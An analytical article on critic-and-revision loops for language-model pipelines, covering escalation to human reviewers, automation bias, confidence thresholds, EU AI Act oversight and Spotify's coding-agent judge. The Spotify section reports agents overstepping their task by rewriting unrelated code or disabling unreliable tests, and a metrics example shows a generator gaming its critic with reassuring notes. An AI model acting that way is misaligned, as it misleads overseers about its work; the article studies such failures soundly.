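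A better critic can also reverse the result. With reviewers at 90%, a second attempt helps if f is below about 0.038, a third if below 0.023 and a fourth if below 0.016. At f = 0.02, allowing four attempts instead of one hardly changes overall accuracy but cuts the share of items sent to people from 63% to 33%.

Accuracy isn't the only consideration, since reviewers' time costs money. If a review costs r, an attempt costs g and a wrong delivery does damage L, another attempt is worthwhile when

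s × r > g + s(h − π)L.

The left side is the saving on reviews, and the right side is the cost of the attempt plus the damage from additional errors. If attempts cost almost nothing, a second attempt is worthwhile only if delivering a wrong output does less damage than the cost of about 3.8 reviews. The limit falls to 2.6 reviews for the third attempt and 2.1 for the fourth. If a lawyer's review costs €50, a second attempt is worthwhile only if a wrong summary does less than about €190 of damage.

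In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, a human review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. An error therefore costs only about 1.6 reviews, so cheap retries would always be worthwhile in the mixed example. The paper's cost model also assumes that reviewers catch every error, which makes escalation look better than it is.

After four attempts with the original critic and the better reviewers, about 2,960 of the 10,000 items are wrong. The critic accepted 95% of these, so reviewers never saw them. Perfect reviewers would raise overall accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so improving the critic or escalating earlier would help much more.

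### How accurate reviewers are

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers who check whether debt cases meet the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who has not responded. Their accuracy was about 88% without help. An AI assistant that linked its findings to passages in the case file raised accuracy by 5.3 points and cut review time by over a quarter. This task suits review because each case breaks down into separate requirements and the links make the assistant's findings easy to check.

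Reviewers are right much less often on harder judgements. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. When the AI's prediction was likely to be harmful, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the prediction. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the mixed example, reviewers who were right 62% of the time would fall just below the break-even point for a second attempt.

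Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

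These results suggest that the handover report could mislead the reviewer, because the draft it contains is probably wrong. In the mixed example, 92% of drafts rejected on the first attempt are wrong, as are 98% of those rejected on the fourth. The effect may be weaker here, because an escalated draft comes with a list of failed checks, whereas the clinicians saw wrong predictions without a warning. A cautious design would still have the reviewer judge the item from the source before opening the draft, at least for short items.

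Hiding the draft is also only a partial solution. In another group in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the system withheld the harmful predictions and displayed "the model defers to you". This restored only part of the lost accuracy, and clinicians failed to give needed treatments more often than when they worked without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they were instructed to make their own assessment.

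A poor report can also mislead. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people tend to approve detailed, authoritative descriptions of code changes without checking them. If a description links a change to the wrong problem, later summaries repeat the mistake, and the system may choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. The paper makes this argument about a proposed design and has no measurements to support it. But the risk applies to escalation too, since a report that mentions only the wrong notice period may keep a lawyer from noticing that the price is also wrong.

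In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In one experiment, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and people with the AI's advice reached 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was 73% accurate, people 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better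 when to trust the AI.

By October 2026, the same researchers had an automated pipeline for gathering newer studies of generative AI, described in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). Its 420 papers gave similar results, with people and AI together outperforming people alone by 0.53 but falling short of the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This is encouraging for escalation, which divides items between the loop and the reviewers, but the comparison is exploratory and doesn't establish a cause. *AutoAnalysis* also relies on AI agents to select studies and extract numbers, with only small human audits.

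*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the papers in the 2024 analysis and attributes the disappointing average partly to experiments that neglected human learning. If that is right, telling reviewers which of their decisions later proved wrong could raise their accuracy.

### Hard cases and heavy workloads

Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary work may not apply to the items a loop escalates. Suppose reviewers settle 95% of easy items and 70% of hard ones correctly. In the mixed example, they would get 77% of the escalated items right if escalation followed the first attempt, but only 71% if it followed the fourth, because almost all the remaining items would be hard. When accuracy varies like this, h in the formula has to be the reviewers' accuracy on the items that the critic would accept on the next attempt. For the second attempt, h is 83%,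 because easy items are more likely to pass.

The mix of items can also affect judgement directly. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people each classify 150 galaxy pictures that a model had deferred. People who received mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than people who received a more even mix. Exploratory analysis suggests that they expected a balance and began to doubt their correct answers after giving the same one many times in a row. Nearly every rejected draft is wrong, so reviewers may similarly pass some because they expect a few to be right. The galaxy task required no expertise, so lawyers or engineers may react differently.

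Overloading reviewers can make immediate escalation less accurate than later escalation, reversing the earlier result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow when agents produce more code. Suppose a pipeline handles 1,000 of the mixed items a day and its reviewers can examine about 210 carefully, with 90% accuracy. Escalating after three attempts fits this capacity. Escalating after one attempt would send reviewers 520 items, and if rushing lowered their accuracy below 72%, the pipeline would deliver fewer correct results than with three attempts.

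Reviewers also check less if they think errors are rare. In an experiment from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. Reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no brief went out with a wrong figure. The reviewers seem to have been language models, so the experiment illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it in people.

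*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals with serious errors and blocking the resulting action if a reviewer approves one. Planted errors are the most direct test. Quick approvals can result from careless review or good drafts, but a reviewer who approves most of the planted errors provides little protection.

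### Escalating on estimated confidence

A pipeline can escalate before reaching the retry cap by estimating how likely each judgement is to be right and handing over those below a threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose this threshold with a statistical guarantee for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The user sets a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, such as 10%, and a probability δ that the guarantee may fail.

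The method needs a calibration set of pairs with known human preferences (500 pairs in the main tests). It starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the model disagrees with people on the pairs above the threshold, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops before the bound exceeds α. With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold that admits 100 calibration pairs is acceptable if the model disagrees with people on at most five of them. Ten disagreements would match the target exactly, but would leave too large a chance that the true rate is higher.

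Models tend to be overconfident, so Jung and colleagues estimate confidence by simulating several people's judgments. They show the model examples of different people's preferences, have it judge a pair of responses once in the role of each person, and average the results. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low and the pair goes to a stronger model, which is what the paper means by "escalate". If confidence is also low for the strongest model, the system abstains. A pipeline could send those cases to people.

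On a set of summaries with a 90% target, the method judged 55.7% of the pairs and left the rest undecided. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, consistent with the guarantee set by δ. Relying on GPT-4's own confidence covered 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of splits.

The guarantee is only of agreement with the majority of people, who may be wrong. It covers the accepted judgements as a group, so agreement can be much lower than average for one type of item. It also assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues found that it still held when the texts came from different models, but a loop also changes the mix by leaving harder items for later attempts. A threshold calibrated on first drafts may therefore be too lenient for third drafts.

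The guarantee does not cover the cases escalated to human reviewers, which people also find harder. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority answer for pairs the system judged, compared with 82% for pairs on which it abstained. Some of these cases have no clearly right answer, so adding a second reviewer or clarifying the standard may help more than having one reviewer take more care.

Confidence is least useful for deciding what to escalate when a model is sure of a wrong answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways to select answers to financial questions for human review when reviewers could check 20% of them. Methods based on the model's output caught 7–25% of the confident errors, while picking answers at random would catch about 20%. Probes of the model's internal activity caught 26–40%, but they require access that many commercial models don't provide.

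A better estimate of confidence can still save reviewers a lot of work. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) concerns models that reconstruct patients' courses of treatment. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients when they were selected at random, 62% when they were selected by the model's stated confidence, and 45% when they were selected by a method that uses the evidence for each answer.

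If reviewers have time for only a fixed number of items, the ones most likely to be wrong aren't always the best to send. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank each answer by

(risk of error × ease of correction × impact) / cost of review.

They tested this on 720 artificial answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Almost all the answers selected were wrong, whether ranked by risk alone or by the full formula. But the evidence allowed a definite correction for about 43 of those chosen by risk and 102 of those chosen by the formula.

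The test involved no people, and its score gave credit only for corrections. A real reviewer could also withhold a wrong answer that is too difficult to fix, so ranking by risk is more useful than it appeared in the test. The formula also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, including every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. Ease of correction should count for less in a pipeline where withholding answers is acceptable.

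### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse a result, and stop the system.

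The article does not generally require a person to approve every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law in areas such as law enforcement or border control. But a loop that shows people only rejected drafts may fall short of the general oversight duty, because overseers must also be able to reverse outputs that the critic accepted.

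The Act also names automation bias, and providers must enable the people overseeing a system to be aware of it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Article 14 sets no minimum accuracy for reviewers, so a provider would need its own evidence to show that its oversight is effective, such as results from tests with planted errors.

According to an annotated copy of *Article 14*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

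## Measuring whether the loop improves what is delivered

Output quality means the correctness of what reaches the user, judged by a standard outside the critic. Pipelines usually report other numbers, because nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate them. The usual ones are the pass rate (the share of drafts that the critic accepts), the critic's average score, and the share of items that the pipeline completes without a person. Each can rise while a smaller share of the delivered outputs is correct, as in these worked examples:

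| Measure | What changes | Value of the measure | Delivered outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | The critic becomes more lenient and f rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 48% → 66% | 75% → 55% |
| Critic's score | The generator adds a reassuring note to each summary but reads the contracts less carefully | 7.4 → 8.2 | 70% → 60% |
| Items completed | The cap rises from zero regenerations to three | 48% → 85% | 75% → 67% |

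The pass rates assume a single attempt with p = 0.4 and t = 0.9. The scores assume a hypothetical critic that gives correct summaries 8 points and wrong ones 6, plus one point for the note. The completion figures come from the mixed example, where half the items are easy and half are hard.

The higher cap in the mixed example also raises correct deliveries from 36 to 57 per 100 items, and wrong ones from 12 to 28. Whether users are better off depends on how much harm a wrong output does. A single percentage doesn't show this trade-off, so a team should report how many of the items entering the pipeline end in a correct delivery, a wrong delivery, a handover to a person or no output at all.

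Spotify's data scientists use experiments with real users to check their judges. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, if a judge's scores improve but user outcomes don't, the judge is measuring something other than what creates value.

### A fair test

To measure what a loop adds, a team should compare results with and without it on the same first drafts, as Tanveer did, because separate runs can differ by chance. When Arimbur ran Llama 3.3 70B three times with the same opening prompt, the model solved between 81.1% and 84.1% of the problems on its first attempt, a three-point difference that is as large as the gain from many loops.

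The graders must be independent of the critic. If the same tests decide when the loop stops and whether the result is correct, every accepted draft counts as correct, so the critic appears never to accept a wrong one. Human graders should also not know which outputs went through the loop.

A loop also makes more attempts than a single pass, and extra attempts help even without feedback. The right control uses the same amount of computation to generate fresh drafts, stopping when the same critic accepts one. Any remaining difference between the loop and the control comes from showing the generator its old draft and the critic's comments.

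Finally, the measurement has to include escalated items. Suppose one loop delivers 50 of 100 items, 45 of them correctly, and sends the 50 hardest to people. Another delivers all 100 and gets 80 right. If we count only delivered items, the loop that escalates looks better, with 90% correct against 80%. But if its reviewers settle 60% of the hard items correctly, it ends with 75 correct results after 50 human reviews.

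### Revisions against fresh drafts at equal cost

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared self-repair with generating the same number of independent programs from the same model. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for the APPS coding challenges and revised each one once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. When it wrote two programs and made ten revisions of each, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent programs. An ordinary loop is closer to the second arrangement, because it keeps revising one first draft.

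Better feedback made a larger difference. When human programmers explained the bugs instead of GPT-4 doing so itself, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

These models are long out of date, and newer experiments have refined the comparison. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave three small Qwen coding models up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks, always starting from the same failed first drafts. In one condition, the model received only the task again. In the others, it saw its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, with the test results, or with the test results and an instruction to diagnose the fault before rewriting. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

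| Model size (parameters) | No retry | Fresh drafts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test results | Test results and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Test results seem to help the smallest model, which scored 12.2 points higher with them than with no retry, but it scored 6.1 points lower than with fresh drafts. The notice works like a placebo, because it gives the model another attempt and its old program but no information about the fault. The real test results did at most 2.6 points better than the notice, a difference that could be chance.

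Anchoring seems to be the reason. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for fresh drafts. The harm shrank as first drafts got better, and Verma found the same pattern in a second family of models. At 7 billion parameters, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Fresh drafts also used fewer tokens than revisions, though the saving was often smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract's figure of 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens applies to the comparison with revisions based on written diagnoses. Compared with revisions based on plain test results, fresh drafts used half as many output tokens with the smallest model and only about 10% fewer with the other two. The same tests served as critic and grader, so the experiment cannot show whether revisions or fresh drafts lead to more false acceptances.

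For questions with a single short answer, majority voting is another way to use the same token budget. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared seven methods with voting at equal token use, running Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics collections. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse.

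Self-Refine, the original loop from 2023, used roughly five to six times as many tokens as a single answer. Its accuracy was identical to the single answer's in five of the six settings and lower in the sixth. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% on competition problems with or without Self-Refine, while voting with the same token budget reached 73.0%. But voting has no obvious equivalent for contract summaries, since two good summaries rarely use the same words.

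Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, in which the model judges its own answer and tries again if it finds fault. The smallest model approved every answer it gave, even though more than half of its answers to the competition problems were wrong. It therefore never retried, which made the method look efficient. A team that records how often its critic rejects a draft would notice this at once.

Results for stronger models are more favourable to feedback. In Arimbur's comparison, two of them solved more problems with revisions than with fresh drafts, but only four and six more out of 164. Feedback may not have caused these gains, because the revisions ran with random variation switched off, while the fresh drafts needed it on.

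Two experiments from October 2026 controlled the token budget more closely. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), models proposed patterns to explain the two games. Three of four recent models scored higher on average with feedback than with independent proposals, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. Each average covers only three short runs. The result was clearer in *SimAuthor* (2026), where models wrote scientific simulators. A loop with 100 attempts beat the best of about 380 independent programs on all six tasks, by 0.06 to 0.26 points. The best independent programs scored between 0.30 and 0.53.

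A simulator is a large program that can be partly right, so each revision can keep what works, whereas a short function is often wrong as a whole and quick to write again from scratch. This difference between the tasks probably matters as much as the strength of the model, although no experiment here varied both.

The quality of the feedback limits the gain. In *ExecCritic* (2026), GPT-5.6 repaired software using feedback from model-written tests. Its success rate rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. With feedback from the benchmark's own tests, it reached 89.7% and 73.4%. The starting figures come from a single round without tests, so part of each gain may be due to the extra attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark's tests may also have revealed arbitrary requirements that the task descriptions left out.

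### Formatting repairs that look like better reasoning

A loop can also raise measured accuracy without changing any answers. Most benchmarks use a program to find the final answer in a model's reply, and they mark the reply wrong if the program finds none. If the first reply reaches its length limit before giving an answer and the revision gives the right one, the revision counts as a correction, though the model may have already worked out that answer the first time.

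Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated this effect from real changes of answer. They had models answer a question and then review their work, and split the change in accuracy into

change in accuracy = content + recovered − lost.

"Content" is the net gain among questions where both replies were readable. "Recovered" is the share of questions where an unreadable reply became a readable, correct one, and "lost" is the share where a correct reply became unreadable.

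The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 14.5 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after reviewing its answers. Only 0.8 points of that gain came from changes in content. The rest came from making replies readable, since nearly a fifth of the first replies had been unreadable.

The model may have changed its answer even when a reply was unreadable, so Chen and colleagues ran a further test. They kept all the reasoning the model had written, before and after review, and made it end each reply with one of the permitted letters. The gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. Across the six settings where at least 8% of first replies were unreadable, forcing a readable answer removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. The remaining points may reflect better reasoning, or the forced ending may have prompted some new answers.

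Changing the prompts could reverse the conclusion. Review appeared to lower the 2-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 5.3 points with prompts that often led to cut-off replies, but to raise it by 8.0 points with repaired prompts. In another setting, the 4-billion-parameter model continued its unreadable replies from the words "Therefore, my final answer is", and 63.5% of the resulting answers were correct. The full review produced correct answers for 19.2% of the same questions.

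Some changes were real. Both the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models improved slightly on short factual questions, and the two smallest models often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found no gain in content for two much larger models, but in four of the five settings used for those models, too many replies were unreadable to meet the study's own quality threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence about systems that format their answers reliably.

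Users benefit when their software can read the output, but a format check and a short retry can achieve this with much less work than a full review. A fair test therefore applies the same format repair to outputs produced with and without the review loop before comparing them.

### Spotify's judge

Spotify's coding agent, Honk, makes changes such as library upgrades across thousands of software components. In December 2025, Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* described two layers of checking. Ordinary programs checked the formatting, built the code and ran the tests. A language model acting as a judge then compared the changed lines with the original instructions. Spotify added the judge because some agents went beyond their task, for instance by rewriting unrelated code or disabling unreliable tests.

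Over thousands of sessions, Spotify's judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent recovered in half of those. Out of 1,000 sessions that reach the judge, about 750 pass at once, 125 pass after a veto and 125 never pass. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge's accuracy, so these figures show only how often sessions passed the judge.

A much more impressive figure comes from Anthropic's *Q&A*, a 2026 interview with Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson. He credited the judge with raising the "success rate on PRs" (pull requests, or proposed code changes) from roughly 20–30% to 80%. However, he qualified the numbers with "if I remember the numbers correctly" and did not define success. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026*, a report on a talk by two other Spotify engineers, discusses the judge but gives no such figure.

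The two sets of numbers are hard to reconcile. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 sessions would have produced a correct pull request without the judge. Even if the judge passed all 300 and all 125 recoveries were correct, only 425 of the 875 delivered pull requests, or 49%, would be correct. To reach 80%, at least 575 of the original 1,000 would have to be correct without the judge. A perfect judge with the same recovery rate would have to veto about 61% of sessions to raise success from 25% to 80%.

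The most likely explanation is that the figures describe different versions of Honk. Gustavsson was talking about its first iterations, when Spotify was also breaking tasks into smaller parts, so the judge may not account for all of the improvement. Success could also have meant something other than correctness, such as whether engineers merged the change.

Even the veto and recovery rates are compatible with a judge that helps and one that does harm. In both of these invented cases, 680 of the 750 changes that pass at once are correct:

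| Out of 1,000 sessions | Helpful judge | Harmful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoed changes that were correct, of 250 | 25 | 200 |
| Recovered changes that are correct, of 125 | 110 | 100 |
| Correct / wrong deliveries without the judge | 705 / 295 | 880 / 120 |
| Correct / wrong deliveries with the judge | 790 / 85 | 780 / 95 |

The helpful judge adds 85 correct changes and removes 210 wrong ones. The harmful judge loses 100 correct changes to avoid 25 wrong ones. In both cases about 90% of what Spotify delivers is correct, so grading only the delivered changes would not distinguish them. Without data on correctness, Spotify's figures leave several things unknown:

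- how many of the vetoed changes were wrong;
- how many recovered changes were correct, and how many merely satisfied the judge;
- how many wrong changes passed without a veto;
- whether fresh attempts would have recovered as many sessions as the judge's feedback did.

To answer these questions, engineers would have to grade a sample of changes, including vetoed ones, as they stood when the judge evaluated them, without knowing the verdicts. Stripe has not published such figures for its agents either.

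By March 2026 Spotify had removed the judge. InfoQ reports that it was too rigid and blocked valid changes, and that verification steps in the agent's prompt were enough once the models improved. Gustavsson attributed the removal only to improvements in models and tools, which he dated to "Claude 3 or 4". Spotify was still describing the judge as part of its standard loop after both models had come out, another sign that his recollections are approximate.

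Spotify kept the builds and tests. Honk now sends its code to Spotify's build system and opens a pull request only after full validation. Output grew from 1,000 merged pull requests in three months to 1,000 in ten days, and human review became the bottleneck. In June 2026, Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reported a 76% increase in pull requests to review across the company. In a talk transcribed in Sozai's *Coding is no longer the constraint*, Gustavsson said that developers often complained about the number of pull requests, and that Spotify already approved some low-risk changes automatically.

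The merge count is a poor measure of quality. The engineers at QCon proposed letting the people who run a migration approve their own pull requests, which would raise the count even if the code stayed the same. Gustavsson says that Spotify's quality metrics have stayed "neutral" while its speed has improved. That is reassuring about the company as a whole, but it doesn't show the effect of removing the judge, because Spotify also invested in better automated tests.

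### When a better generator makes the critic unnecessary

As a generator improves, its critic has fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts to reject by mistake. Let G be the average benefit of rejecting a wrong draft, B the average loss from rejecting a correct one, and C the cost of a check. Both G and B include whatever happens after the rejection. The critic is worth keeping if

(1 − p)(1 − f)G > p(1 − t)B + C.

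If checks cost almost nothing, this becomes

p/(1 − p) < (1 − f)G / ((1 − t)B).

With t = 0.9, f = 0.2 and equal stakes (G = B), the right side is 8, so the critic is no longer useful when the generator is right more than 89% of the time. If the generator were right 95% of the time, the critic would reject 40 wrong drafts and 95 correct ones out of every 1,000.

The limit can be lower still, because a stronger generator's remaining errors are often harder to spot. If f rises to 0.6, the critic is worth keeping only until the generator is right 80% of the time. The limit rises when stopping a wrong draft matters more. If stopping one does five times as much good as a false rejection does harm, the original critic remains useful until the generator is right 97.6% of the time.

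This fits both explanations for the removal of Spotify's judge, since a rigid judge has a low t and better models have a high p. False rejections also seem to have been harmful, because half of all vetoed sessions never recovered. If a generator nearly always passes on its next attempt, a false rejection does little more than add another call.

The same calculation shows why a team might drop a judge and keep its tests. A test suite that misses half of the wrong changes catches fewer errors than the judge in the example. But if it accepts 99.5% of correct changes, it is worth running until the generator is right 99% of the time, again assuming that both kinds of error matter equally and that the checks use few resources.

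Before removing a critic, a team can let it record its verdicts for a few weeks without blocking anything, and have people grade a sample of the drafts it would have rejected. If most of those drafts are correct, the critic may be doing more harm than good, unless the few errors it catches are very serious. The team should also grade some drafts the critic would have accepted, since it cannot estimate t and f from rejections alone. A new generator changes p and f, so the result holds only until the generator is next upgraded.
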